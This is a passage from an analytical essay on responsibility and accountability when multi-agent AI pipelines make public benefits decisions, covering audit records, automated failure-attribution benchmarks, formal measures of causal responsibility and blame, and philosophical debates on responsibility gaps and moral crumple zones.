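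An ethics agent also cannot be held accountable for the result. It can produce an explanation, but no ombudsman can sanction it, and it cannot compensate the claimant. If the caseworker signs whatever it recommends, she becomes accountable for a judgement she did not make.

### Whether people should defer to a moral adviser

Even if an ethics agent gave better moral advice than any caseworker, relying on that advice might still be objectionable. Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything wrong with "moral deference", which means accepting a moral judgement on someone else's word.

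David Enoch defends deference by pointing to the people who bear the risk. A caseworker who insists on her own judgement when an adviser is more reliable is more likely to wrong a claimant. Her moral independence would be an odd justification to offer the claimant. Alison Hills objects that someone who defers may do the right thing without understanding why it is right. Without that understanding, they cannot explain the decision properly or work out what to do when the next case is slightly different.

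Both points matter for a public official. The claimant mostly wants the right decision, but she is also owed a reason, and "the software advised it" is not a reason. An adviser that gives reasons the caseworker can check would meet much of Hills's objection. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu have proposed an artificial moral adviser roughly like this, which would help its users apply their own moral principles consistently. In a benefits agency, the principles would have to come from the law and the leadership's agenda, because the caseworker's personal morality is not the claimant's concern.

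Enoch's argument also depends on the adviser being more reliable. High usefulness ratings do not show that it is, and it is unclear what evidence could show this on questions where reasonable people disagree.

Some philosophers doubt that machines can make moral judgements at all. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, considers machines that learn moral principles from examples and must check each new judgement against all their earlier commitments. Passamonti uses Turing's proof about programs that may never finish to argue that nobody can guarantee such a machine will always reach a decision. A military drone, for example, might still be deliberating when it has to act. Passamonti concludes that the machine is not a moral agent.

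The argument proves less than it seems to, because engineers can build a particular program that always stops. MALEA's limit of two rounds is a crude way to do this, and a drone or a benefits pipeline could hand the case to a person when time runs out. People also sometimes fail to decide. An ethics agent can detect a missing consent form without being a moral agent.

### A hardship case

Suppose the benefits agency paid a father of two €1,800 too much because he reported a pay rise late. The rules let the agency recover up to €150 a month, and let it reduce or pause recovery in cases of "serious hardship", which they do not define. The family has €1,500 a month, pays €850 in rent and is two months behind on the rent. The assessment agent proposes to recover €150 a month for a year, which would leave €500 a month for three people.

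| Job | What it involves here | Who or what should do it | How the agency can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding issues | Notice the arrears, the children and how little is left after rent | The ethics agent, in every case | Plant cases of hardship and count the misses |
| Recommending | Compare the options, retrieve past decisions and say which facts are missing | The ethics agent, with the caseworker free to disagree | Compare its advice with decisions that several caseworkers made separately |
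| Authorising | Decide how much to recover and when | The caseworker, within limits the leadership sets | Review her reasons and the results of appeals |

The ethics agent's objection cites the hardship rule and the rent arrears. Software can confirm that both are in the file, so the objection can automatically pause the recovery until a person decides, much as in Ali's evidence gate. The agency loses almost nothing from a short delay.

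The agent then sets out three options: €150 a month for 12 months, €50 a month for 36 months, or a six-month pause. It finds 20 similar cases, in which caseworkers reduced the payments 11 times and paused them nine. These counts don't show which choice was better. The agent also reports that the file doesn't record whether the landlord has started eviction proceedings.

The caseworker phones the father, who says the landlord has agreed to wait if he pays off €100 of the arrears each month. If he also repays the agency €150 a month, the family will have €400 to live on. If he repays €50, they will have €500. She chooses €50, writes down why, and checks that the payment schedule has changed. Another caseworker might have paused recovery altogether, and the father can appeal if he thinks she should have.

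If dozens of such cases arrive each month, similar families will get different answers depending on who handles the case. The leadership could set a minimum amount that recovery must leave each household, and the software could automatically reduce payments wherever the minimum applies. A family above the minimum could still be in serious hardship, so the agent should not be allowed to reject that family's request for relief.

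## Tracing a failure to the agents and people who caused it

The claimant who lost her housing benefit over the back pay can appeal. The refusal letter gives only the result, so the agency then has to trace the decision back to the misread payslip and find out why nobody caught the error.

### What records an investigation needs

Suppose the caseworker had approved the refusal on her screen. To reconstruct the decision, the investigator would need seven kinds of record:

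| Record | What it helps to settle | In the back-pay case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of each agent | Which agent acted, and which agent or person started it | The evidence agent produced the income figure |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Whether a rerun tests the same system | The agency may have changed the evidence agent's instructions since |
| Delegated permissions | Who allowed the action | The orchestrator let the action agent stop payments |
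| Messages, as received | Where the error crossed a handoff | The assessment agent received "€2,600" and no payslip |
| Tool calls and their results | What an agent did, whatever it reported | The evidence agent opened the payslip and read both sums |
| Approvals | Who approved what, and when | The caseworker approved the refusal after ten seconds |
| Evidence each approver saw | Whether the approver could have caught the error | Her screen showed "income above limit" |

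Each copy of an agent needs its own identifier and a link to whatever started it, because the orchestrator may start three copies of the evidence agent with different instructions, and a role name would not distinguish them. If all five agents reach the payment system through one shared account, that system's log will show only that the agency stopped a payment. When one agent acts at another's request, the log has to name both. Otherwise a payment that the evidence agent had no authority to make will look like the action agent's own decision.

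The agency needs to know which versions of the model and instructions were in use at the time of the refusal, because suppliers update models and developers edit instructions. If either has changed since then, a rerun might give the right answer and hide the fault. The agency also needs this information to find other claimants who may have lost money in the same way.

The agency could easily lose the last record in the table, because software often builds a screen from live data and keeps no copy. If a developer later adds the payslip to the page, it will look as though the caseworker had it in front of her. The system should save what it displayed at the time.

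Cranefield and Oren note that an artificial agent that may have to account for its conduct may also need to decide what information to keep. This could save storage, but an agent that has misread a payslip has no reason to treat the payslip as important. It is safer for ordinary software outside the agents to keep the basic record, which the agents can add to but not edit.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties start on the same postponed date as the Act's oversight rules. Six months may be too short for a benefits agency, which should keep records of a refusal for at least as long as the claimant can challenge it.

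### How well software finds the decisive step

Reading a long run by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the error that caused a failure. Most use Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. People labelled each run with its decisive error, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. A method has to name that step and the agent that took it. In the first tests, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

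Newer methods are much more accurate. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used information from which earlier steps, mark the suspicious ones, and trace where each error came from and what it affected. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. Another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that table at step 16, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. Across all 184 runs, its best version identified the right agent in 72.3% and the exact step in 52.7%.

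*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects the steps that contributed to the final answer and shows a model those steps in detail, with a brief outline of the rest. Its best version found the exact step in 46.7% of the same runs, compared with 39.1% when the model received the full text of every step. An agency should keep the whole log, but it may get a better answer by giving the model a well-chosen part of it.

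In the back-pay case, the assessment agent also relied on a wrong figure, but it received that figure from another agent. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tries to make this distinction by checking whether an agent introduced an error at a handoff, passed one on or repaired it. BLADE also found the exact step in about 47% of the Who&When runs but, unlike CoLFA, it didn't have the correct answer to the task. An investigator often won't have it either.

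Results from different papers are only roughly comparable. *FALAT* (2026) reports finding the exact step in 46.0% of the benchmark's shorter, automatically generated runs. When Guo and colleagues adapted the same method to their own set-up, the figure was 37.3%.

#### Planted errors are easier to find

Who&When is small, so researchers also create failures. *Who&When Pro* (2026) has 12,326 of them, made by replaying the opening steps of a successful run and then inserting an error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the benchmark keeps only errors that turned success into failure, so there is good evidence that the labelled step made the difference. Methods score far higher on these failures:

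| Failed runs | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When: 184 natural failures | DeFA | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant: 218 natural failures | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
| LongRCA: 1,140 runs, averaging 156 steps | CoLFA | 23.6% |
| Who&When Pro: 300 planted errors | DeFA | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro: 6,257 planted errors | RecordRoute | 90.9% |

Some of the difference probably comes from clues left by planting the errors. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model on patterns of words and characters. It still found 86.8% of the planted errors after they masked the content words, which suggests it was not relying mainly on what the agents had got wrong. On types of agent system it had not seen in training, it found 49.0%, about the same as always choosing the last step (49.4%).

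Guo and colleagues found a more obvious clue to the planted errors. In 636 of 811 runs, the orchestrator's log of its own instructions differed from the actual messages only at the step with the planted error. They removed this log before testing. An agency investigating a real failure should not expect scores as high as those on planted errors.

#### Natural failures may have several causes

Low scores on natural failures are also hard to interpret. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible causes, and that earlier methods scored poorly largely because benchmarks accepted only one. A method could therefore be marked wrong for a defensible answer. If careful analysts can disagree about the decisive step, a high score does not establish who was at fault either.

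A tool can also find a mistake that isn't the one that caused the failure. When BLADE marked a decision as introducing an error, that decision was the labelled cause 59.5% of the time in one set of planted errors, but only 11.9% of the time in Who&When.

Most of these methods never test whether fixing the chosen step would have prevented the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge this without rerunning anything, which matches how people labelled the benchmark. The benefits agency can do better by correcting the income to €1,400, rerunning the rest of the pipeline several times and counting how often it still refuses the claim.

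For now, automated attribution is most useful for deciding where an investigator should look first. On 126 short natural failures, averaging about nine steps, RecordRoute's top three choices included the labelled step 77.8% of the time. But these methods can only choose from the steps in the log, so they can't identify the developer who left the payslip out of the handoff or the director who set the March deadline unless the log includes those decisions.

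### Degree of responsibility

Finding the first mistake does not settle how much each party contributed, because the refusal also needed every later check to miss it. In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for cases like this. If something was a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change before the outcome depended on this one alone. Anything that was not a cause gets zero.

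Suppose the evidence agent miscalculates the income, and a program that compares figures, the ethics agent and the caseworker all miss the error. Any one of these three could have stopped the refusal by objecting, with nothing else changed, so *k* = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The same is true of the evidence agent, since there would have been no wrong refusal without its mistake, so the four degrees add up to 4.

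The result changes if the agency requires more than one objection to stop a refusal:

| Objections needed | *k* for each check | Each check's degree | Evidence agent's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

If two objections are needed, the caseworker could have stopped the refusal only if another check had also objected, so she is less responsible for staying silent. The measure is sensible here, because a check that can stop an action alone has more influence over the outcome.

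It also gives an error a lower degree when another error would have caused the same failure. If the evidence agent had also misread the tenancy agreement, and that error alone would have led to a refusal, correcting either error would have made no difference unless the other was corrected too. The degree for each error would fall from 1 to 1/2, although the claimant would be no better off.

### Shapley values

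Some investigators want shares that add up to the whole harm, perhaps to decide which repair to pay for first. They can use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. The method adds the parts one at a time, records how much each part changes the result, and averages those changes over every possible order.

Suppose the agency reruns 100 back-pay claims. It can repair the evidence agent, the caseworker's review, both or neither:

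| Faults left in place | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Evidence agent only | 20 |
| Review only | 0 |
| Both | 90 |

The evidence agent's fault adds 20 wrong refusals if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 55. The weak review adds nothing if it comes first, because there is no error to miss, and 70 if it comes second, so its value is 35. The two values add up to all 90 wrong refusals.

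For *n* parts, the value of part *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum covers every group *S* of the other parts, and *v*(*S*) is the harm when only the faults in *S* remain. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

Only this formula satisfies four assumptions: the shares add up to the total, parts with identical effects get equal shares, a part that never changes anything gets zero, and the shares for two separate harms can be added together. The method also assumes that the agency can say what a repaired part would do and can estimate the result for every combination. Ten parts give 1,024 combinations, and the agency would have to run each one many times because agents' behaviour varies.

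The shares also depend on how the investigator divides up the system. Suppose the review was weak because the screen left out the payslip and the caseworker had too little time. Fixing either problem would have been enough, because she would have opened the file if she had had more time, and would not have needed more time if the screen had shown the payslip. If the investigator counts these as two separate faults, each gets 23.3, and the evidence agent's share of the same 90 refusals falls from 55 to 43.3.

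### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

Neither measure depends on what anyone knew or was supposed to do. Both could give the blameless employer a positive score for paying the wages and back pay together. The evidence agent has the largest Shapley value, but it is software and deserves no blame.

Chockler and Halpern separately define a party's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected to have, given what it believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0. But if each marksman thought all ten rifles were equally likely to hold the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

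The calculation for the caseworker would start from how likely she thought it was that the refusal was wrong and that her objection would stop it. If the agency had told her that software had already checked the income, she might have put that likelihood close to zero. An investigator can also use what she should have known, but that depends on her training and duties, which rerunning the pipeline won't reveal. It also matters that someone else decided to give her only ten seconds and a summary.

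### A theorem about feedback loops

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some systems the shares of responsibility cannot add up to the whole. They set four conditions, or axioms, for dividing responsibility among the people and AI agents in a system:

1. Attributability: a party can have a share only if it had some causal effect on the outcome.
2. Foreseeability bound: a party's share can't exceed the probability with which it could predict the outcome, given its action and what it knew.
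3. Non-vacuity: at least one party has a share above some minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to systems with a feedback loop that includes both people and AI agents. For example, in a loop of three, the assessment agent might send a proposal to the ethics agent, which sends comments to the caseworker, whose response goes back to the assessment agent for a new proposal.

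An agent's executive autonomy is how far it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and its epistemic autonomy is how far it forms its beliefs independently of the supervisor. Both range from 0 to 1, and their product is the agent's compound autonomy. Let Λ (lambda) be the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in the loop, and *n* the number of members, human and AI, in the smallest such loop.

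The proof has three steps. First, it picks an outcome that only members of the loop can affect, so by the first axiom nobody else can have a share. Second, it argues that no member can predict this outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because each depends on agents whose behaviour is partly hidden from the others. By the second axiom, this caps each share, so all the shares together come to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Third, completeness requires them to add up to 1. That is impossible if *n*(1 − Λ) is less than 1, which happens when

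Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

In the loop of three, suppose both agents have executive and epistemic autonomy of 0.9 each. Their compound autonomy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, above the threshold of 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Each participant's share of the responsibility is then at most 0.19, so the three shares total at most 0.57, and at least 0.43 of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The two agents together can be assigned up to 0.38, and the only person in the loop at most 0.19.

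The threshold rises with the length of the loop. With the same agents, the limits would be:

| Members in the loop | Threshold | Most that can be assigned when Λ = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.83 | All of it |

Strangely, the theorem would no longer apply if the agency passed each proposal through three more officials, even if none of them could predict the outcome better than the caseworker.

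Pipelines without feedback avoid this problem entirely, however autonomous their agents are. The original benefits pipeline is one example, because each claim moves from evidence to decision and no response comes back. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that organisations avoid small loops by preventing agents from adapting to a reviewer's response within the same decision. But that would also stop agents from asking the caseworker useful questions during the work, such as whether the extra €1,200 is back pay.

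They also conclude that transparency and audits cannot solve the problem if autonomy stays the same. By their definitions, though, transparency can lower autonomy. If the caseworker could see more of the agents' evidence and their epistemic autonomy fell to 0.7, their compound autonomy would be 0.63, below the threshold for a loop of three.

Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the model is internally consistent. Nobody has yet measured these kinds of autonomy in a working system.

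### Whether the theorem's premises hold

The completeness axiom treats responsibility as a fixed total, so one party's share leaves less for the others. Degrees of responsibility have no fixed total, since three silent checks and a careless agent can each have a degree of 1. Courts can also hold several parties each liable for the whole of a harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this legal rule in support of completeness, but it seems to be evidence against the axiom.

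The paper also considers a weaker axiom, in which the shares need only reach some fraction γ (gamma) of the total. The threshold then becomes 1 − γ/*n*. If γ is one half, the loop of three has a threshold of 0.83 and passes. The weaker axiom still assumes that there is a total amount of responsibility to divide.

The foreseeability bound is harder to accept. Suppose the agency's director knows that 2% of refusals are wrong and runs the pipeline anyway. The director foresaw a 2% chance of error in any particular refusal, so the axiom caps the director's share of responsibility for a wrong one at 0.02, even though the director knew the risk. People usually judge blame by whether someone could have foreseen the risk and took reasonable care. A person who could have foreseen it and didn't take reasonable care can be fully to blame, even if the harm was unlikely.

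The value of the cap is also doubtful. In the example, no member of the loop can predict a refusal with a probability above 0.19. But if only the loop can affect whether there is a refusal, the same cap applies to predicting no refusal. The two probabilities must add up to 1, but under the cap they add up to at most 0.38.

The mistake seems to be assuming that an unpredictable agent makes the outcome unpredictable. If 95% of claims of some kind are refused, the caseworker can expect a refusal without knowing how the agent reasons. An intermediate step in the paper's appendix includes this base rate, but the final cap leaves it out. The arithmetic still works if everyone's foresight is that poor, but that can't be inferred from high autonomy alone.

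The proof also needs an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect. The paper argues that such an outcome always exists, because changing an outsider's action does not change the rules by which the loop's members respond to one another. But an outsider can change what those members respond to. For example, the evidence agent is outside the loop of three, and its wrong income figure led to the refusal.

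Other people outside the loop set its rules. The pipeline's developer decided that the assessment agent would receive a total without the payslip, and the agency's leadership set the deadline and the caseworker's workload. A different choice by any of them might have prevented the refusal, so they had a causal effect and the first axiom allows them a share. The theorem excludes them only because it treats the loop as fixed, and they are the obvious people to ask about the missing 0.43.

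## Moral responsibility of developers, operators and supervisors

The people who designed the pipeline and set its deadline helped to cause the wrongful refusal, but so did the blameless employer. Before people blame someone, they usually want three conditions to hold:

- the person's conduct contributed to the harm;
- the person had enough control to prevent it;
- the person knew, or should have known, that it might happen.

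An official who carelessly misreads a payslip and then signs the refusal herself meets all three conditions. In the pipeline, different people meet different conditions. The caseworker who approved the refusal after ten seconds could have stopped it, but had no particular reason to think it was wrong. The leadership knew the rule on back pay but not how the agents worked, while the pipeline's developer may have known how the agents worked but not the rule. Each of them has a fairly good excuse, and all of these excuses may be true.

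### Responsibility gaps and many hands

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) presents his argument as a dilemma. Blame requires knowledge and control, but nobody can fully predict or control a machine that keeps learning from its surroundings. Society must therefore either stop blaming people for what such machines do or stop using the machines.

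Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this problem is older than learning machines. Government departments and large companies were already producing harms without a culprit, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. When dozens of people each contribute a little to a decision, perhaps none of them knew or controlled enough to deserve blame for the result. Many people would contribute to the benefits agency's decisions even if its pipeline ran on ordinary software. AI adds more contributors, along with models whose reasoning even their developers can't fully follow.

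They also argue that "the responsibility gap" is really at least four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others could fairly blame | Every party has a true excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own conduct to one another | The caseworker can only repeat "income above limit" |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to citizens | The agency refers questions to a supplier that keeps its design secret |
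| Active responsibility | People who see a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to meet it | The supplier's engineers think fair treatment is the agency's concern |

One kind of responsibility gap can exist without another. For example, a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis that turns out to be correct has harmed nobody, but may still be unable to tell the patient the reasons for it.

The public accountability gap matters most for a benefits agency. Officials who met claimants in person used to have a lot of discretion. When software takes over the decisions, much of that discretion passes to data analysts and the people who turn the law into code, whose work outsiders rarely see. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors that could not or would not disclose why their software had failed in US welfare systems.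 Better logs might help with that problem, but they would do little about engineers who don't think preventing harm is part of their job.

### Whether the gaps are rare or harmless

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that responsibility gaps are much to worry about. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. Its autonomy doesn't excuse her, because she was negligent. It would excuse her even less if she had known the risk was high, or had wanted someone to get hurt.

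Anyone who believes in responsibility gaps must either say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless and malicious people, which is hard to believe, or accept that it does not and explain what sort of conduct it does excuse. Königs thinks nobody has explained this.

He adds that the remaining gaps would be mostly harmless. Under his account, everyone can still blame, fine and punish careless developers and operators, which addresses the common fear that they will take less care if nobody can blame them. The duty to compensate victims may not depend on blame.

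Two other sceptical arguments reach similar conclusions. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that when a machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or responsibility traces back to designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the question to ask is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this if the risk is as low as technology allows and no individual bears too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for AI.

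In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne argues against Königs that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody is as nonsensical as a calamity that bothers nobody. Their dispute is partly about the word "gap". Königs says that if it means a *problematic* absence of responsibility, his claim becomes that there are no gaps.

His argument is strong for a single careless engineer, but he deliberately sets aside the problem of many hands, which is the problem at the benefits agency. He expects some of his findings to carry over, and they do where somebody was plainly negligent. They help less when each party's lapse is too small to deserve serious blame but the lapses together cause a household to lose its home. The developer skipped one test, a manager cut review time by a few minutes and the caseworker trusted a summary. It is fair to blame each of them a little, but that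 may seem too little blame for the harm.

### Moral crumple zones

The opposite danger is that the wrong person gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its central term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person, usually the one nearest the machine, who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

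One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no indicator for that valve and no direct gauge of the cooling water, so the operators had to judge the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. Over a third of the core melted.

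Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed a control room that misled them, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the clogged equipment and told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Elish notes that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

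The caseworker's screen is like that control room. It shows a result that depends on the payslip but doesn't show the payslip itself. When the refusal becomes public, the log will show that she approved it after ten seconds. The supplier can say that the software applied the income limit correctly, and the agency can announce that it has retrained her. These statements are all true, but the next caseworker still gets the same screen. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) warns that this is especially likely when a human-in-the-loop requirement amounts to rubber-stamping.

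Some accidents don't produce a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operators couldn't have seen the fault, and that the public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first, when months of enquiries had already traced them to the manufacturer. The caseworker couldn't see the fault in her case either, but her name is on the approval, and a journalist could find her name long before anyone reconstructed the handoffs.

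This does not excuse front-line staff in general. The caseworker would deserve a good part of the blame if they had been given the payslip and enough time to read it.

### Operators who choose to have little control

A natural remedy is to hold people responsible for a harm only to the extent that they could actually have prevented it. The caseworker would then bear little responsibility, and the managers who set her workload would bear more.

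But some people choose to have little control. Suppose the agency's director turned down a version of the pipeline that displayed payslips, because reviews would take longer, and asked not to receive error rates. When the wrongful refusal is discovered, she can truthfully say that she knew nothing about it and could not have stopped it. If the principle counted only control at the moment of the refusal, her decision to avoid this information would reduce her responsibility.

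Judgments of responsibility should also count earlier choices. A drunk driver may have almost no control over the car when it hits someone, but had plenty when deciding to drink and drive. The director had full control over whether to buy the pipeline and on what terms. Baum and colleagues likewise treat the decision to deploy a system as part of the duty to oversee it. People can therefore be responsible because of control they gave up or control their job required them to obtain.

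Giving up control can also be reasonable. If tests showed that software calculated awards more accurately than staff did, the director could stop checking each award without being to blame for occasional errors. The same reasoning applies to the caseworker to a limited extent. She could have told her managers that ten seconds was not enough. If she never did, it is fair to ask her why, but it would be unreasonable to say that she should have resigned.

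### Owing an answer without being at fault

Sometimes everyone really has taken reasonable care. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people may still be responsible, in the sense that they owe an answer. The example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Kiener proposes that someone is morally answerable for a harm if two things are true:

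1. they caused the harm or contributed to it;
2. they had a duty beforehand to guard against harm of that kind.

The driver meets both, since everyone who drives has a duty to guard against accidents. Kiener calls this *strict* moral answerability, a term borrowed from law, because it requires no fault. It differs from strict liability, which can bring punishment or an order to pay. The driver owes the child's family an acknowledgement and an account of what happened, which could be as short as saying that he did his best and failed.

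The argument starts from the idea that the reason behind a duty remains after someone fails to fulfil it. A parent who promised the children a trip to the beach and could not take them still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as going the next day or at least apologising. Likewise, the driver's reason to protect pedestrians doesn't disappear when one of them dies. If he shrugged and called it bad luck, he would wrong the family a second time. Kiener thinks answerability explains this better than rival theories, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

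The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. On his view, people answer for harms that reflect their judgement, and the driver made no bad judgement that he could now correct. The driver also had no opportunity, in the moment, to respond to the reasons against hitting the child. Kiener replies that the chance to take precautions beforehand is also a kind of opportunity, and the driver had it every time he checked his brakes.

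Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, apply this to people who send AI agents to work. A principal can't foresee each action, but writes the agenda, inspects the results and revises it, and each step is a chance to take precautions. If harm follows, the principal may reply in several ways:

- with a justification, that the agenda and the checks were adequate and nobody did anything wrong;
- with an excuse, that the agenda should have mentioned back pay but nobody could reasonably have been expected to think of it;
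- by showing that the harm fell outside the principal's duties, or that the agent did not cause it;
- with an acknowledgement or apology, if no other reply is available.

The principal may be blamed if it is at fault and has no excuse. The claimant's right to an answer comes from her interests, which the agenda was supposed to protect. She keeps that right even if the agency can't reconstruct how the agents reached their result.

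#### Too many people to ask

On this view, the agency and the pipeline's developer can each owe a full answer for the same refusal. The view therefore avoids the assumption behind the theorem about feedback loops, which is that responsibility is a fixed amount for people to divide. A small contribution may make the duty to answer less pressing, but it doesn't remove it. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

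When responsibility is abundant, nobody has time to question every engineer, tester, manager and regulator who shares it, but picking out a few seems arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone can voluntarily take responsibility, which lets others fairly hold that person to account. In the benefits case, the agency should probably do this first, because the claimant already deals with it and, unlike her, it can demand answers from its suppliers.

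Strict answerability works well when explanations are missing, but it helps less when someone thinks a person deserves blame and nobody is available to blame. Kiener puts the burden on critics to show why anyone would need blame once everyone involved has given an honest answer. An evicted claimant might reply that they still need money for rent, which an explanation doesn't provide. Baum and colleagues accept that compensation is a separate question.

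### The objection from moral luck

Suppose two agencies write the same agenda with the same care, and neither thinks of back pay. The first never receives a back pay claim, but the second does, and the claimant loses her home. It seems unfair to treat their leaders differently, because only luck separates them. Critics could say that judging a principal by her agenda turns bad luck into fault, because it treats an agenda that happened not to cover a case as inadequate.

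Baum and colleagues reply that owing an answer does not imply being at fault, so luck cannot turn a duty to answer into fault. Both agendas were equally good or bad, and the unlucky leadership can offer the excuse that nobody would have foreseen the case. Taking on a role also means accepting some luck, as it does for surgeons and drivers.

The reply protects the unlucky leadership from undeserved blame, but luck still decides which leadership has to face a claimant, because under Kiener's first condition nobody owes an answer until a harm occurs. This seems tolerable when the burden is to explain and apologise, but it would be much harder to defend if the burden were punishment. The lucky agency has the same gap in its agenda and should fix it when it hears what happened to the other agency.

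### Whether an agent can be responsible

Holding the evidence agent responsible for its mistake confuses two meanings of "autonomous", according to Medsker and Virmani (2026) in *The accountability vacuum*. Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without a person prompting each step. In Immanuel Kant's philosophy, autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself by moral principles one has thought through and accepted. Medsker and Virmani say that current AI systems are autonomous only in the engineering sense. They add that "the system acted autonomously" sounds like an explanation but draws attention away from the people who set its permissions and decided to use it.

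Other philosophers leave open the possibility that an AI system could itself be responsible. Christian List has compared AI systems with companies and states, which many people hold responsible even though they have no single mind. If an organisation can be responsible because it forms judgements and responds to reasons, a sufficiently capable AI system might be responsible too. The comparison doesn't help much with the evidence agent. A company has money to pay compensation, directors who can change its policies and a reputation to lose, whereas a copy of the evidence agent may exist only until the claim closes.

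Cranefield and Oren take a more practical position and ask what agents would need to take part in accountability, without first settling whether agents deserve blame. One agent could demand an account from another, question it and send back a corrected plan. For example, the assessment agent might ask how the evidence agent reached €2,600 and tell it to leave out back pay in future. They also expect a rational agent to prioritise goals for which it could be sanctioned. This works only if designers have made the agent respond to sanctions, so it is closer to quality control than to punishment.

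The dispute over whether an agent can be morally responsible matters less than it may seem. If responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided, the developer and the agency would owe just as much even if the agent were responsible too.

### How people actually assign blame

*In the loop, out of sync*, a conference paper from 2026, tested whether ordinary people care how closely a person supervises an AI system. In two experiments, 780 participants read about Astra, a system that sorts hospital patients by urgency. Astra wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died a preventable death. Participants rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

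In the first experiment, which had 260 participants, the nurse was in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. A nurse who was out of the loop had no part in the decisions once the system was running. Whether the nurse was in or on the loop made almost no difference to anyone's rating. Taking the nurse out of the loop changed the nurse's rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, presumably because people blamed the nurse less for a decision the nurse could not stop. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed, by at least 0.73 standard deviations, while Astra's stayed about the same.

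The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions of meaningful human control. When it did not, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but these effects were small, explaining roughly 2% and 3% of the variation in ratings. Ratings of the nurse's responsibility didn't measurably change.

So participants blamed the nurse no less when the system was badly designed, which is what Elish's account would predict. But on a more charitable reading, they may have thought that the board's failure added to the total blame without reducing the nurse's part, as Kiener would say.

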